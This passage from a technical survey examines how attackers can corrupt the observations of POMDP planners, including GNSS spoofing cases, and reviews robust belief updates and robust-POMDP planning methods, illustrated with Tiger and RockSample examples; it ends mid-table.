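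For any one relabelling, the probability of reaching the decoy is easy to calculate by solving a set of linear equations over pairs of robot position and controller node. Rahmani and colleagues prove that choosing the best relabelling, however, is NP-hard, by translating the knapsack problem into it. In the knapsack problem, a hiker must pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Here each item is a reading, its weight is the amount that altering the reading counts toward the attacker's limit, and its value is the resulting increase in the chance of reaching the decoy.

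In the translated problem, each reading occurs in only one place. The problem is hard because the attacker must commit its budget to changes before knowing where the robot will go. It would be easy if the attacker could wait and see. The proof also relies on some changes using more of the budget than others. If every change used the same amount, the hiker could take the most valuable items, so the proof does not show that this case is hard.

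To find the best relabelling, Rahmani and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a form that commercial solvers handle well. It has two main kinds of variable:

- x(o,o′) is 1 if the attacker turns reading o into o′, and 0 otherwise.
- z(s,n,o) is the probability of reaching the decoy when the robot is at s, its controller is at node n and it receives the label o.

The solver maximizes z at the start while keeping the total cost within the budget. The robot knows where it starts, so the attacker must leave the first reading alone. Each reading also needs exactly one replacement, a condition missing from the published list of constraints.

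The equations that link each z to the next contain products x · z, which a linear program does not allow. A new variable l replaces each product, subject to l ≥ 0, l ≤ z, l ≤ x and l ≥ z − (1 − x). The replacement is exact because these conditions force l to be 0 when x is 0 and to equal z when x is 1.

The main experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid with seven sensors. The robot must go from one corner to the opposite one and avoid a hazard in the central cell, which serves as the decoy. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. The controller maps each sensor's label to "go north" or "go east", and in cells without a sensor it uses the last label it received.

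| Readings the attacker may change | Probability of entering the hazard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.862 |
| 4 or more | 0.864 |

As in Tiger, most of the attacker's effect comes from one well-placed change, in this case the first, which accounts for about four fifths of what the attacker can achieve. This change affects a sensor near the start of the route and makes the robot turn towards the hazard too early. The robot then has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, of reaching the hazard along a single path of four correctly executed moves, and other paths add to this probability.

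Rahmani and colleagues also solved grids of up to 45 × 45 cells, where the program had more than 1.6 million variables, but always with the same seven sensors. The number of possible relabellings depends on the sensors, not the cells, so these runs provide little evidence about large sensor networks.

The robot is also easy to attack because its controller turns each label into a heading without checking whether that label is possible at the robot's position. A planner with a belief about its position might assign the false label zero probability there, in which case its belief update would fail instead of steering it into the hazard. Given the relabelling, such a planner could undo any change that kept all the labels distinct, just as a Tiger planner can undo inversion if its model includes it. It could not fully undo the attacker's best single change on the 5 × 5 grid, which gives two sensors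 the same label.

### What a real attacker would need

The attacker in the meta-MDP knows the true state, the real reading, and the victim's policy and current belief, and it can replace a reading before the victim uses it. Few real attackers have all of these advantages, but some matter less than one might expect. In Tiger, an attacker that doesn't know where the tiger is can make the planner open the wrong door 15% of the time by reversing the first growl. That is the most it can achieve without knowing the location, even if it hears the growls. Knowing the location doubles the damage. Timing matters more. If the attacker reverses the third growl instead of the first, the planner opens the wrong door only 6% of the time, because three quarters of the games are already over.

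Replacing a reading can be easy when the sensor relies on a public radio signal, as in satellite navigation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines spoofing as broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver calculate a false position or time. An attacker can do this without breaking into the aircraft. The real signals are very weak, and according to a 2024 working-group report quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, false ones overpower them "quite easily".

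BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French accident investigator based on preliminary Romanian data, describes a flight from London Luton to Bacău in Romania on the night of 1–2 December 2025. Warnings of faults in both GPS receivers appeared several times during the descent. The navigation system still indicated high accuracy, but the aircraft was about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that marks the approach to the runway. As the crew tried to return to the beam, the ground-proximity system warned of terrain. They climbed away, asked controllers for headings and landed safely.

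BEA calls the cause a disruption of GPS data and does not mention spoofing. *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*, from the Romanian news outlet Desteptarea, reports that the airline's inquiry blames spoofing and found no permanent fault in the aircraft. Romania's official investigation was still open at the time of that report. According to the airline's timeline, controllers told the crew ten minutes before the terrain warning that the radar position and the cockpit position differed by about 3.5 nautical miles. The instruments looked normal, and the inquiry lists trust in GPS, confirmation bias and fatigue among the contributing factors.

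Airliner navigation systems combine satellite and inertial measurements into one position estimate, though they don't run a POMDP solver. EASA lists errors in this estimate among the possible effects of spoofing. If the airline is right, false readings moved the estimate by miles while its stated accuracy stayed high, which is also how an unaware planner's belief fails. Neither account suggests that anyone targeted this flight or timed the signals to suit its approach, so the incident is evidence that attackers can alter observations, but not of how they would choose the most effective alterations.

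Some spoofers seem to choose their signals to exploit a particular rule in the victim's policy. *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes broadcasts that make every receiver report that it is at an airport. The likely targets are consumer drones programmed to land when they detect that they are in restricted airspace. The spoofer needs to know only that rule, and can ignore the drone's true position because the same false reading works everywhere. Since consumer drones of one model run the same software, an attacker could buy one and experiment on it, much as the learning attacker of McMahan and colleagues practises on repeated runs of one policy.

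Spoofers now also broadcast false positions that move, most often in circles. Romano and colleagues fed such tracks to a simulated F-16. It had no other sensors to cross-check its position, so it was probably more vulnerable than a real aircraft. On the circular tracks, the aircraft crashed only in configurations that took its heading from the false satellite data, although spoofing could still lead it off course when it had its true heading. For one circle and one sensor configuration, the aircraft crashed after 56 seconds with one false location and after 207 seconds with another.

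## Belief updates that limit the weight of suspect observations

One false growl does so much damage in Tiger because the planner treats it as 85% reliable. The planner can limit this damage by giving readings less weight, either always or only when they look wrong. Most of the methods below change only one part of the planner, the likelihood O(o|s′,a) in Bayes' rule. They work well against occasional false readings but badly when the sensor is wrong most of the time.

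### Smaller steps for every reading

The simplest repair raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a)^w · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means that the planner rescales the results to add up to 1. Statisticians call the outcome a tempered, fractional or power posterior. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier work chose the power by rule of thumb and used the same power for all data.

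Raising the likelihood to the power w multiplies each log-odds update by w. With w = 0.5, a growl in Tiger moves the log-odds by 0.87 instead of 1.73. Five false growls then bring the log-odds to −4.3 instead of −8.7, but honest growls also have half the effect, so the planner still needs about seven of them to return to even odds.

Another repair mixes the likelihood with a uniform one:

O_ε(o|s′,a) = (1 − ε) O(o|s′,a) + ε/|Ω|

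Here |Ω| is the number of possible observations. This is the correct likelihood for a sensor that, with probability ε, replaces its reading with a random one. In Tiger, ε = 0.2 lowers the assumed accuracy to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.78, and the step becomes ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27.

In Tiger, both repairs are equivalent to assuming a less accurate sensor. They differ in RockSample, where the planner treats a check made at the rock as infallible. If the rock is good, a false "bad" reading has a likelihood of zero, and raising zero to any positive power leaves it at zero. The mixture replaces the likelihoods of 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1, so the reading can change the odds by a factor of at most 9. In general, this cap is 1 + |Ω|(1 − ε)/ε, so it becomes weaker as the number of possible readings, |Ω|, grows. With the same ε, it is about 4,000 for a sensor with a thousand readings.

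The uniform part also assumes that false readings are uniformly distributed, but an attacker has no reason to choose them that way. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) models GPS spoofing of small drones with a similar mixture, but the mixture's second part is an adversarial reading from an allowed set.

Boustati, Damoulas and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Bayesian Filtering via Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from a more general form of Bayes' rule, in which any loss function can take the place of the negative log-likelihood. Their choice of loss replaces the likelihood with

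G(o|s′) = exp( O(o|s′)^β / β − Σₓ O(x|s′)^(β+1) / (β + 1) )

where x runs over all possible observations. (For continuous readings, the sum becomes an integral.) As β approaches 0, the update becomes the ordinary one. In Tiger the sum is the same for both sides and cancels, which leaves a step of (0.85^β − 0.15^β)/β, or 1.07 when β is 0.5. At a rock in RockSample, the step is 1/β = 2, where the ordinary update has no limit.

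Boustati and colleagues suggest choosing the β that best predicts past data, and scoring the predictions with a measure such as the median error so that outliers don't determine the choice. In a particle filter, only the weight formula changes, and the extra computation is negligible for common likelihoods.

These three repairs shrink each step but cannot reverse the drift, because its direction depends only on how often the growls are right. Under the opposite kernel, the drift goes from −1.73 to −1.27 with the mixture and to −0.87 with w = 0.5, so the planner still becomes sure of the wrong door, but more slowly.

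Whether slower is better depends on the attack. Suppose the planner opens a door once its belief passes 95%. A smaller step then means that it waits for a larger lead of growls on one side. These are the undiscounted returns with a penalty of 20:

| Update | Lead needed | No attack | Attacker reverses one growl | Weakening kernel | Opposite kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 6.4 | −2.9 | −3.1 | −22 |
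| Mixture, ε = 0.2 | 3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | −5.0 | −23 |
| Power, w = 0.5 | 4 | 4.3 | 1.1 | −8.4 | −24 |

Caution helps only against the attacker with a single reversal. It lowers reward by 0.8 or 2.1 per game when nobody attacks, and it also lowers reward under the two permanent kernels, where extra listening loses more than it gains.

These figures assume that the planner keeps its old threshold. If the designer recomputes the best policy for an assumed accuracy of 0.78, that policy is still to wait for a lead of two. The planner then computes lower beliefs but acts exactly as before, so the mixture neither reduces its performance nor protects it from corrupted observations.

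### A classifier that reports its own doubt

A fixed ε treats a clear reading and a blurred one alike. The Perception-Based Beliefs method of Schäfers and colleagues sets the weight separately for each camera image. It uses an image classifier f, which takes an image z and gives a probability for each value of the part of the state that the camera can see, s_v. The update is

b′(s′) ∝ f(s′_v|z) · O(y|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

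where y stands for the readings from any other sensors. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the image given the state, and a classifier gives the reverse. The two are proportional if all visible states are equally likely beforehand, which the method assumes. With a perfect classifier, the result equals the ordinary update.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so the method also computes an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1 for each image. One rule ignores the image if u exceeds a threshold, usually 0.1. The other replaces f with

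u/n + (1 − u) f

where n is the number of visible states, and ignores the image if u is 0.5 or more. This is the mixture from before with u in place of ε. By default the score comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

In the Intersection test, a car has to decide when to cross, using images of a traffic light and an unreliable siren detector. Crossing on red carries a penalty of 100, and crossing in front of an ambulance another 200. In FlowerGrid, an agent works out its position on a 5 × 5 grid by recognising the species of flower in its cell. With clean images, the average discounted returns over 1,000 runs were:

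| Planner | Intersection | FlowerGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true visible state | −3.32 | 57.8 |
| Classifier at full weight | −3.57 | 56.6 |
| Weighting rule | −4.11 | 56.5 |
| Threshold rule | −4.47 | 52.3 |
| Ignores the camera | −15.4 | 24.3 |

At the intersection, the weighting rule lost about 5% of the camera's value and the threshold rule about 8%. In FlowerGrid, the weighting rule lost almost nothing and the threshold rule lost 13%. Neither rule noticeably changed planning time. On two versions of a third problem, FrozenLake, the returns differed by at most 0.01.

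Schäfers and colleagues then added random black and white pixels to some images, enough to lower the classifier's accuracy to about 40%, or replaced images entirely with such noise. All three versions of their planner lost performance more slowly than the learned agents they compared it with, and the threshold version beat the planner without a camera in every test. A stricter threshold helped at the intersection when many images were noisy. It hurt in FlowerGrid, where giving the classifier full weight worked best, probably because a noisy picture of a flower still narrows the choice to a few of the 25 species.

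The intersection was also where noise did the most damage. The classifier often gave the wrong color for a noisy image with high confidence, and neither rule can catch a mistake when the uncertainty score is low. Suppose the light is red and the classifier assigns 98% to green and 1% each to red and yellow. Under the weighting rule, the image multiplies the odds of green against red by about 5 when u = 0.4 and by about 74 when u = 0.01.

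An attacker would aim for that case. The noise in these experiments was random, not chosen to fool the classifier or timed to arrive at the worst moment. The images used for planning also contained the same share of noise as the test images, so the planner had in effect learned the noise rate in advance. The results are good evidence that the method can handle random noise at a known average rate, such as snow on a lens, but they don't show whether it can handle a deliberate attack, such as a sticker designed to make a red light look green.

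### Judging a reading by how surprising it is

A planner can also compare each reading with the one it expected. Duran-Martin and colleagues do this for the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking something like a position when the belief is a bell curve. Their weighted observation likelihood filter raises the likelihood to a power that falls as the surprise grows:

w = 1 / (1 + (y − ŷ)² / (c² r))

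Here y is the reading, ŷ is the prediction, r is the variance of the sensor noise, and c sets how quickly trust falls. This has the same effect as raising the assumed noise variance for that reading from r to r/w.

With a prediction variance of 1, a noise variance of 1 and c = 2, a reading 10 units from the prediction moves an ordinary Kalman filter's estimate by 5 units and the weighted filter's by 0.37. A reading 100 units away moves them by 50 and 0.04. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that a single reading can shift the ordinary filter's belief without limit, while its influence on the weighted filter is bounded. They tested the weighted filter on 500 simulated tracks of a moving object, in which 5% of the readings gave double the true position. It followed the object, which the ordinary filter failed to do, and ran just as fast. Two older robust filters took about four and five times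 as long.

The bound suggests that a clever attacker would send moderately false readings instead of extreme ones. In the example, the most effective false reading is only 2.8 units from the prediction, and it moves the estimate by 0.7. The bound limits the effect of a single reading, so an attacker can still draw the estimate away from the true state with a long run of such readings.

The method slows the response to uncorrupted readings, so one that is 2 units from the prediction moves the estimate by 0.67 instead of 1. Duran-Martin and colleagues say that their method does not handle sudden changes in the true state, since an uncorrupted reading of such a change looks like an outlier. The method also assumes a belief with a single peak, so it cannot be applied directly to Tiger.

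Some filters reject suspicious readings outright. *Robust Filtering* (2025) gives each reading a hidden yes-or-no variable that indicates whether the reading is an outlier, infers that variable along with the state, and in effect ignores any reading it identifies as an outlier.

Applying the same idea to Tiger is risky. There are only two possible growls, so a surprising growl is one that contradicts the current belief. If the planner gives contradictory growls half weight and an attacker has already convinced it of the wrong side, the correct growls that follow are the ones it discounts. With uncorrupted readings, the belief then recovers by an average of 0.48 in log-odds per listen instead of 1.21. If contradictory growls had less than 0.15/0.85, or 18%, of the normal weight, the belief would on average move further from the truth even though every reading was uncorrupted. The planner can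 also start with the wrong belief without any attacker, because an uncorrupted microphone gets the first growl wrong 15% of the time.

Outliers also cause trouble when the planner must decide which kind of situation it is in. Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, study a model that switches between hidden regimes and creates a new regime when the data fit none of the old ones. They prove that reducing the weight of surprising readings alone does not bound an outlier's influence on the inferred regimes, because the outlier fits every known regime badly and the model creates a new one to explain it.

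Their remedy is to choose the regime for a batch of readings together, so that one outlier cannot force a switch. They tested it on 2,500 simulated readings from three regimes, with 1% replaced by extreme values. The standard model and the version that only reduced weights each created more than 30 false regimes. The batched version found the correct number of regimes and cut the forecasting error from about 102 to 46.

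Batching delays the detection of real changes. The batched model detected them 3.4 steps late on average, compared with 0.2 steps or less for the other two models, although those two missed about two thirds of the changes. On stock order data, where regimes can change quickly, the tuning procedure chose a batch size of one, which switches batching off. Reducing weights without batching can also increase error. On hourly electricity demand, it gave an error of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the standard model and 0.47 for the batched one.

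A POMDP planner has a fixed list of states. If the list includes a state such as "sensor broken", in which any reading is about equally likely, one strange reading can shift the belief to that state because the reading is much less likely in the others.

### A hidden variable for a compromised sensor

The mixture likelihood assumes that false readings occur independently, but a microphone that has been tampered with usually stays that way. A planner can represent this by adding a lasting hidden variable for the sensor's condition to the state. Tiger then has four states, because the tiger is on the left or the right and the sensor is normal or inverted.

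Let t be the planner's prior trust, the probability that the sensor is honest. An honest sensor with the tiger on the left produces growls on the left 85% of the time. So does an inverted sensor with the tiger on the right. No sequence of growls can separate these two states, so their relative probabilities never change. If p is the belief in "left" of a planner that trusts the sensor completely, the belief of the cautious planner is

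b = t p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

This belief never exceeds the trust t if t is above one half. With 90% trust, one growl on the left gives a belief of 0.78, two give 0.876 and three give 0.896. After one growl, the mixture with ε = 0.2 also gives 0.78, since in both models any single growl has a 10% chance of being inverted. After two, the mixture gives a higher belief, 0.926, because its faults are independent and average out over many readings, unlike a lasting fault.

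Listening also never changes the planner's trust in the microphone. The tiger is equally likely to be on either side at the start, so a working microphone and an inverted one produce any given sequence of growls with the same probability.

When the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 20, a planner with 90% trust in its sensor still does best by waiting until one side leads by two observations. This is exactly how a fully trusting planner behaves, so the extra variable only doubles the state space, and the planner loses just as much if the sensor is inverted.

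With a penalty of 100, opening a door has an expected return of 110b − 100, which is positive only if the belief b is above 91%. A planner with 90% trust can never reach that belief. If it can walk away for a return of 0, it never plays, and it gives up an expected return of about 5.2 when nobody has tampered with the microphone. If it has to listen or open, it still opens eventually, because an expected loss of a little over 1 is better than the penalties for listening forever. Its best policy is then to wait for a lead of three growls, with a return of −5.7. Because listening also reduces the return, the planner needs about 95% trust before the game is worth starting.

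This limit applies only to faults that imitate an honest sensor in another state. If a compromised microphone produces random growls, the growls do provide evidence about whether it is compromised. Five growls in a row from the left raise trust in the microphone from 90% to 98% and the belief in "left" to 99%. Five growls from each side lower trust from 90% to 24%. A planner with this trust variable can then recognise the belief trap and stop listening.

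The opposite kernel is always wrong, so a long run of growls from the same side is evidence for it. An honest microphone would produce 14 such growls in a row only about 10% of the time. After such a run, a planner with 90% trust would consider it more likely that the tiger was on the other side. A single growl from the other side rules out the opposite kernel. An attacker who knows where the tiger is can avoid this pattern by letting 15% of the growls be correct, which imitates inversion.

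Evidence from a source other than the microphone removes the limit. Suppose the game continues after the planner opens a door, and the planner sees what was behind it. If it waits for a lead of two before opening a door and finds the safe door where it expected, its trust in the microphone rises from 90% to 99.7%. Opening a door early can therefore be worth a small expected loss, because the result gives the planner evidence about whether the microphone is reliable.

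Some filters track brief and lasting changes together. In *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies*, Meng, Li and Ornik (2025) consider an observer who watches a vehicle head for one of two targets and tries to detect whether it has secretly switched to the other. Each reading has its own outlier variable, and a separate variable marks the time of the switch. The observer calculates, as a ratio, how much better the readings fit a switch than no switch, and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a limit. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The vehicle in their problem is deceptive and the sensor is only noisy, but a planner whose sensor may be corrupted must also distinguish one bad reading from a lasting change.

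All of these calculations need a value for the prior trust, and a designer may have no good basis for choosing between 90% and 99%. In the game with the large penalty, that choice determines whether the planner plays. One way to avoid choosing a single value is to plan with a set of beliefs.

### Repairing a depleted set of particles

When a planner stores its belief as particles, false readings can also remove every particle for the true state. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), a study of planning with missing data, reports that POMCP's belief could collapse when it received an observation that it had not seen in simulation. To keep POMCP competitive, the experimenters gave it the true belief each time, which a deployed planner would not have.

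The usual repair is to add new particles. Schäfers and colleagues ran a version of POMCP that replaced 5% of its 1,000 particles with new ones. In Tiger, if 5% of the particles are replaced after every growl, with the new ones split evenly between the two sides, the belief in the tiger's true side never falls below about 0.03. Two correct observations in a row then raise it above one half, however long the attack lasted.

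The same replacement also limits confidence in correct beliefs. With an honest microphone, two growls raise the belief to 0.94 instead of 0.97, and further growls never raise it above 0.97, so a planner that opens a door only above 0.98 would listen forever. Schäfers and colleagues measured the error as the sum of absolute differences between the particle belief and the exact one, which can range from 0 to 2. With little noise, the error was slightly above 0.1, about what replacing 5% of the particles should produce.

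Adding particles only when the existing ones explain a reading poorly avoids most of this drawback. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) generates new particles when a reading leaves too little weight on the existing ones. *Tru-POMDP* (2025), a planner for robot tasks, asks a language model to propose new states when the remaining weight falls below a threshold such as 0.3. Ordinary readings seldom trigger this step, so the method also makes fewer expensive language-model queries.

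However, the trigger can't distinguish a false reading from a rare true one. The first method generates particles that fit the history of actions and observations, and *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* describes particle injection the same way. If the last observation was false, the new particles fit it anyway.

AIROAS, a planner by Zhang and colleagues, uses a more elaborate repair that moves the existing particles. It introduces each observation gradually by raising its likelihood to a series of powers that increase from 0 to 1. At each stage it reweights and resamples the particles, then makes small random changes to them and keeps the changes that fit. The powers resemble the tempered likelihood, but the series is meant to end at 1, so a false reading eventually gets its full weight. The method therefore represents the ordinary belief more accurately, but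 doesn't correct that belief when the reading is false.

On a RockSample map with 11 rocks, AIROAS earned an average return of 22.9, compared with 21.9 for the next best planner and 12.3 for POMCP. It had the highest average on all six test problems, but its lead over the next best planner was always less than twice the standard error. None of these tests used altered observations. Zhang and colleagues gave comparable planners the same time per decision, so AIROAS's extra computation did not reduce its returns.

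Particle filters also handle a lasting "compromised" variable poorly. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations*, point out that simple particle filters tend to collapse when estimating a quantity that never changes. Resampling copies existing values and never creates new ones. Suppose a Tiger planner marks 10 of its 1,000 particles as having an inverted sensor. The growls don't provide evidence for either group, so repeated resampling changes the group sizes at random until one group dies out. About 99% of the time, the inverted group dies out and the planner can no longer suspect its sensor. The rest of the time, the planner becomes certain that the sensor is inverted.

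Polson and Sokolov recommend calculating the exact distribution of the fixed quantity instead of sampling from it. For a sensor that is either normal or inverted, each particle then needs to store only one extra number, the probability that the sensor is inverted given that particle's history.

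## Planning for the worst observation model in a set

A designer who suspects that a sensor is unreliable can assign a probability to that possibility, but may have no basis for choosing the number. A robust POMDP avoids this choice by replacing the single observation model with a set of models. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Robust Interval Search finds the worst model for a given policy, whereas a robust planner must also find the policy.

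### A game against nature

Researchers usually describe the problem as a game. The planner picks actions, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks probabilities from the set so as to make the planner's return as low as possible. If π is the planner's policy and θ is nature's, the value of the game is

V* = max over π of min over θ of E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Nature can represent an ordinary fault as well as a real attacker. A drifting sensor, for example, cannot push the return below the worst-case value as long as its observation model stays within the set.

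The set is often a list of intervals, such as a growl accuracy between 0.6 and 0.85. To simplify the calculation, most algorithms also assume rectangularity, which means that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. This adds models that the designer did not intend. In Tiger, the set would include a model in which the microphone is 60% accurate when the tiger is on the left and 85% accurate when it is on the right, even if the designer knows that the accuracy is the same on both sides.

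Many methods allow uncertainty only in how the state changes. They still apply to corrupted sensors, because Bovy and colleagues show how to turn uncertainty about observations into uncertainty about state changes by adding the latest reading to the state. The Tiger problem then has four states, such as "tiger on the left, last growl on the right". Listening causes transitions between these states with uncertain probabilities, and the planner observes the last growl without error.

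### A different belief for each allowed model

An ordinary planner can discard its history because the belief summarises it. With a set of models, the same history gives a different belief under each model. Suppose the growl accuracy is fixed somewhere between 0.6 and 0.85. After two growls on the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 at the lower accuracy and 0.97 at the higher one. A cautious planner considering whether to open the right door uses 0.69. At an accuracy of 0.6, it would need to hear nine more growls on the left than on the right to become as confident as an ordinary planner that assumes 0.85 is after two.

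If the accuracy may be as low as 0.5, the lower end of the range stays at 0.5 no matter how many growls the planner hears. In the version of Tiger with a penalty of 100 and a discount factor of 0.95, opening a door at an even belief loses 45 on average, while listening forever loses 20. The worst-case policy is therefore to listen forever, even after a hundred growls in a row from the left. Random growls would almost never produce such a run, so opening a door after one would lower the guaranteed return by less than 10⁻²⁹, but a strict worst-case planner does not allow even that loss. This planner can be held in a belief trap without an attacker altering any growls, simply because the designer thinks the microphone might be useless.

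Worst-case planning can also make a planner listen less. In the version with a penalty of 20 and an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.85, the worst case is 0.6, so the robust planner acts like an aware planner under the weakening kernel. It opens a door after the first growl, with a guaranteed undiscounted return of −3.0.

### Distortion that stays and distortion that changes

A planner can learn a fixed accuracy by listening. If 17 of 20 growls come from the left, that result is about 20 times as likely with an accuracy of 0.85 as with 0.6, so the planner has good reason to discount 0.6. If nature may pick a new accuracy for every growl, the first 20 growls provide no evidence about the accuracy of the next one.

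Opposite growls also no longer cancel when the accuracy changes. A growl on the left with an accuracy of 0.85, followed by one on the right with an accuracy of 0.6, gives a belief of 0.79 in "left". Swapping the accuracies gives 0.21. More listening can widen this range. Suppose a planner always assumes 0.6 for growls that support opening a given door and 0.85 for growls against it. Its belief in the tiger's true side rises on average only if the real microphone is right more than 81% of the time. A microphone that is right 75% of the time is quite informative, but it would make this planner less and less likely to open either door.

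Learning the distortion affects the return when it changes what the planner should do. Suppose the microphone is either normal or inverted, and the game continues after each door, with the tiger moving to a random side. If the setting is fixed, the planner can listen until one side leads by two growls, open a door, and see where the tiger was. This identifies the setting correctly 97% of the time, and later doors are then worth about 6 each. If nature can switch the setting before every growl, it can make the growls uninformative by switching at random. The planner can then do no better than guess immediately, for an average of −5 per door.

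For fully observed problems with rectangular sets, earlier work had shown that the two assumptions give the same value. The planner needs no memory there, so nature has no reason to change its first choice. Bovy and colleagues prove that this fails under partial observability, using a small example. The planner receives one of two signals with equal probability and then picks action a or b. After the second signal the world is certainly in state Y. After the first it is in state X with probability 0.9 and in Y with probability 0.1. The payoffs are:

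| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| X | 200 with probability p | 100 with probability 1 − p |
| Y | 100 with probability 1 − q | 200 with probability q |

If nature has to fix p and q in advance, it sets both to one third, and the value of the game is 66⅔. If it can choose again after seeing the signal, the value falls to 65½. After the first signal, the planner mostly plays b, which does worse when q is low, so nature lowers q to 0.1. After the second signal, the planner mostly plays a, which does better when q is low, so nature returns q to one third. When q is fixed, the planner can keep nature from gaining by lowering it. The planner does this by playing a slightly more often after the second signal (70% of the time instead of 67%), so that any reduction in q helps it after the second signal by as much as it hurts after the first.

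The difference is less than 2%, about as small as the gap that Kraske and colleagues found for their rover on sand. A longer version of the example allows a third assumption, that each of nature's choices becomes fixed once it might have affected the outcome. The value is 74.0 if all choices are fixed from the start, 71.9 under the third assumption and 70.8 if no choice is ever fixed.

The order of play can matter far more. In another example, action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p, action b gives 300 with probability 1 − p, and p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before choosing p, it sets p to 0.1 against a and 0.9 against b, and the planner's expected reward is 30. If nature has to choose first, the planner can pick an action by tossing a coin and expect 150. The state is fully observed in this example, but the uncertainty set is not rectangular because the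 same p governs both actions. For a sensor, the order of play depends on whether the adversary can see where the planner is pointing it before choosing the distortion.

Bovy and colleagues also prove that the game has an equilibrium whenever the number of steps is finite. The planner then has an optimal policy, and it loses nothing if nature knows that policy in advance, provided that nature can't predict the planner's random choices. Whether the same holds for discounted problems with infinitely many steps is still open. They also sort earlier algorithms by their assumptions and find that one, published by Saghafian in 2018, is presented as a method for a fixed unknown model but solves the problem in which the model can change. Its guarantee is safe but may be lower than necessary.

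### Robust value iteration

The first general algorithm came from Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*. It extends the usual recursion for the value of a belief by letting nature choose the probabilities at every step:

V(b) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ b(s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′,o|s,a) V(b′) ]

The inner sum runs over next states s′ and observations o, and b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o under the probabilities p. Osogami proved that V is a convex function of the belief if the set of models is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The algorithm can therefore still represent V by alpha-vectors and pick the highest one, although it may need infinitely many to represent V exactly.

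To build a new vector, the algorithm takes an action and a follow-up plan for each observation, then finds the worst observation probabilities for each state separately. In Tiger, one such plan is "listen once, then open the door away from the growl". If the tiger is on the left, hearing a growl on the left leads to a reward of 10, and hearing one on the right leads to a loss of 20. The lowest accuracy in the set is 0.6, so the plan is worth −1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −3. It is also worth −3 if the tiger is on the right, so the vector is (−3, −3).

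A faster version keeps only the vectors that are best at a chosen sample of beliefs. If linear inequalities define the set, each step is a linear program. The solution includes the worst-case probabilities, which the planner puts into Bayes' rule when the next observation arrives. The planner therefore carries a single belief based on the worst case at that moment, though the real sensor may be behaving quite differently.

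Osogami tested the method on Heaven and Hell, a standard problem in which an agent has to find out which of two places is heaven and which is hell before entering one. The probability of a false reading could differ from its assumed value by up to a constant factor, and the program found a robust policy in 24 seconds. If the model treats a sensor as infallible, its probability of a false reading is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. Sets of this kind therefore also leave out attacks on such sensors, like the rover's sensor when the rover is at a rock.

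No algorithm can solve all such problems exactly. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a danger forever. It proves that a robust POMDP with changing probabilities and a two-player game with hidden states can each be turned into the other. This works because nature can produce any probability in its set by choosing randomly among the set's corners. In Tiger the corners are accuracies of 0.6 and 0.85, and nature can produce 0.7 by picking the higher one 40% of the time. Known results about these games therefore apply to robust POMDPs, including that it is undecidable whether some policy reaches a target with at least a given probability, meaning that no program can answer the question in every case. Exact planning over an unlimited horizon is already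 undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, so this is a weak argument against robust planning in particular. Latha and colleagues also show that a program can determine, in exponential time, whether a policy can keep the system out of danger forever with certainty.

### Robust finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller avoids the problem of multiple beliefs because it doesn't use a belief, but finding a good controller is difficult. Cubuktepe and colleagues published a method for this in 2021, called sequential convex programming. The designer first sets the number of nodes, and the method then improves the controller by solving a series of simpler convex problems.

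Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, build the controller in a loop instead:

1. Pick any model from the set and compute a controller that does well in it.
2. Calculate the controller's worst-case return over the whole set, and keep the controller if it is the best so far.
3. Find a single model in the set that is especially bad for this controller.
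4. Return to the first step with that model, and stop when the guarantee is good enough or time runs out.

The rFSCNet program carries out the first step using a neural network with memory. An approximate planner for the current model generates example runs, the network learns to imitate them, and a clustering algorithm groups the network's memory states into the nodes of a controller. The network keeps what it learned from earlier models, so it gradually adapts to the bad cases. The second step picks the worst case separately at every node of the controller, which makes the guarantee somewhat too low if the real distortion is fixed. The third step has to make one consistent choice because its result must be an ordinary POMDP.

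In the Aircraft problem, the planner must avoid another plane. The other pilot's responsiveness and the chance that the plane changes direction are each known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives guaranteed costs, so lower is better. The figure for rFSCNet is the median of 20 runs with at most nine nodes.

| Method | Aircraft | Evade |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential convex programming, 3 nodes | 116.03 | 37.97 |
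| Sequential convex programming, 9 nodes | 116.58 | 39.78 |
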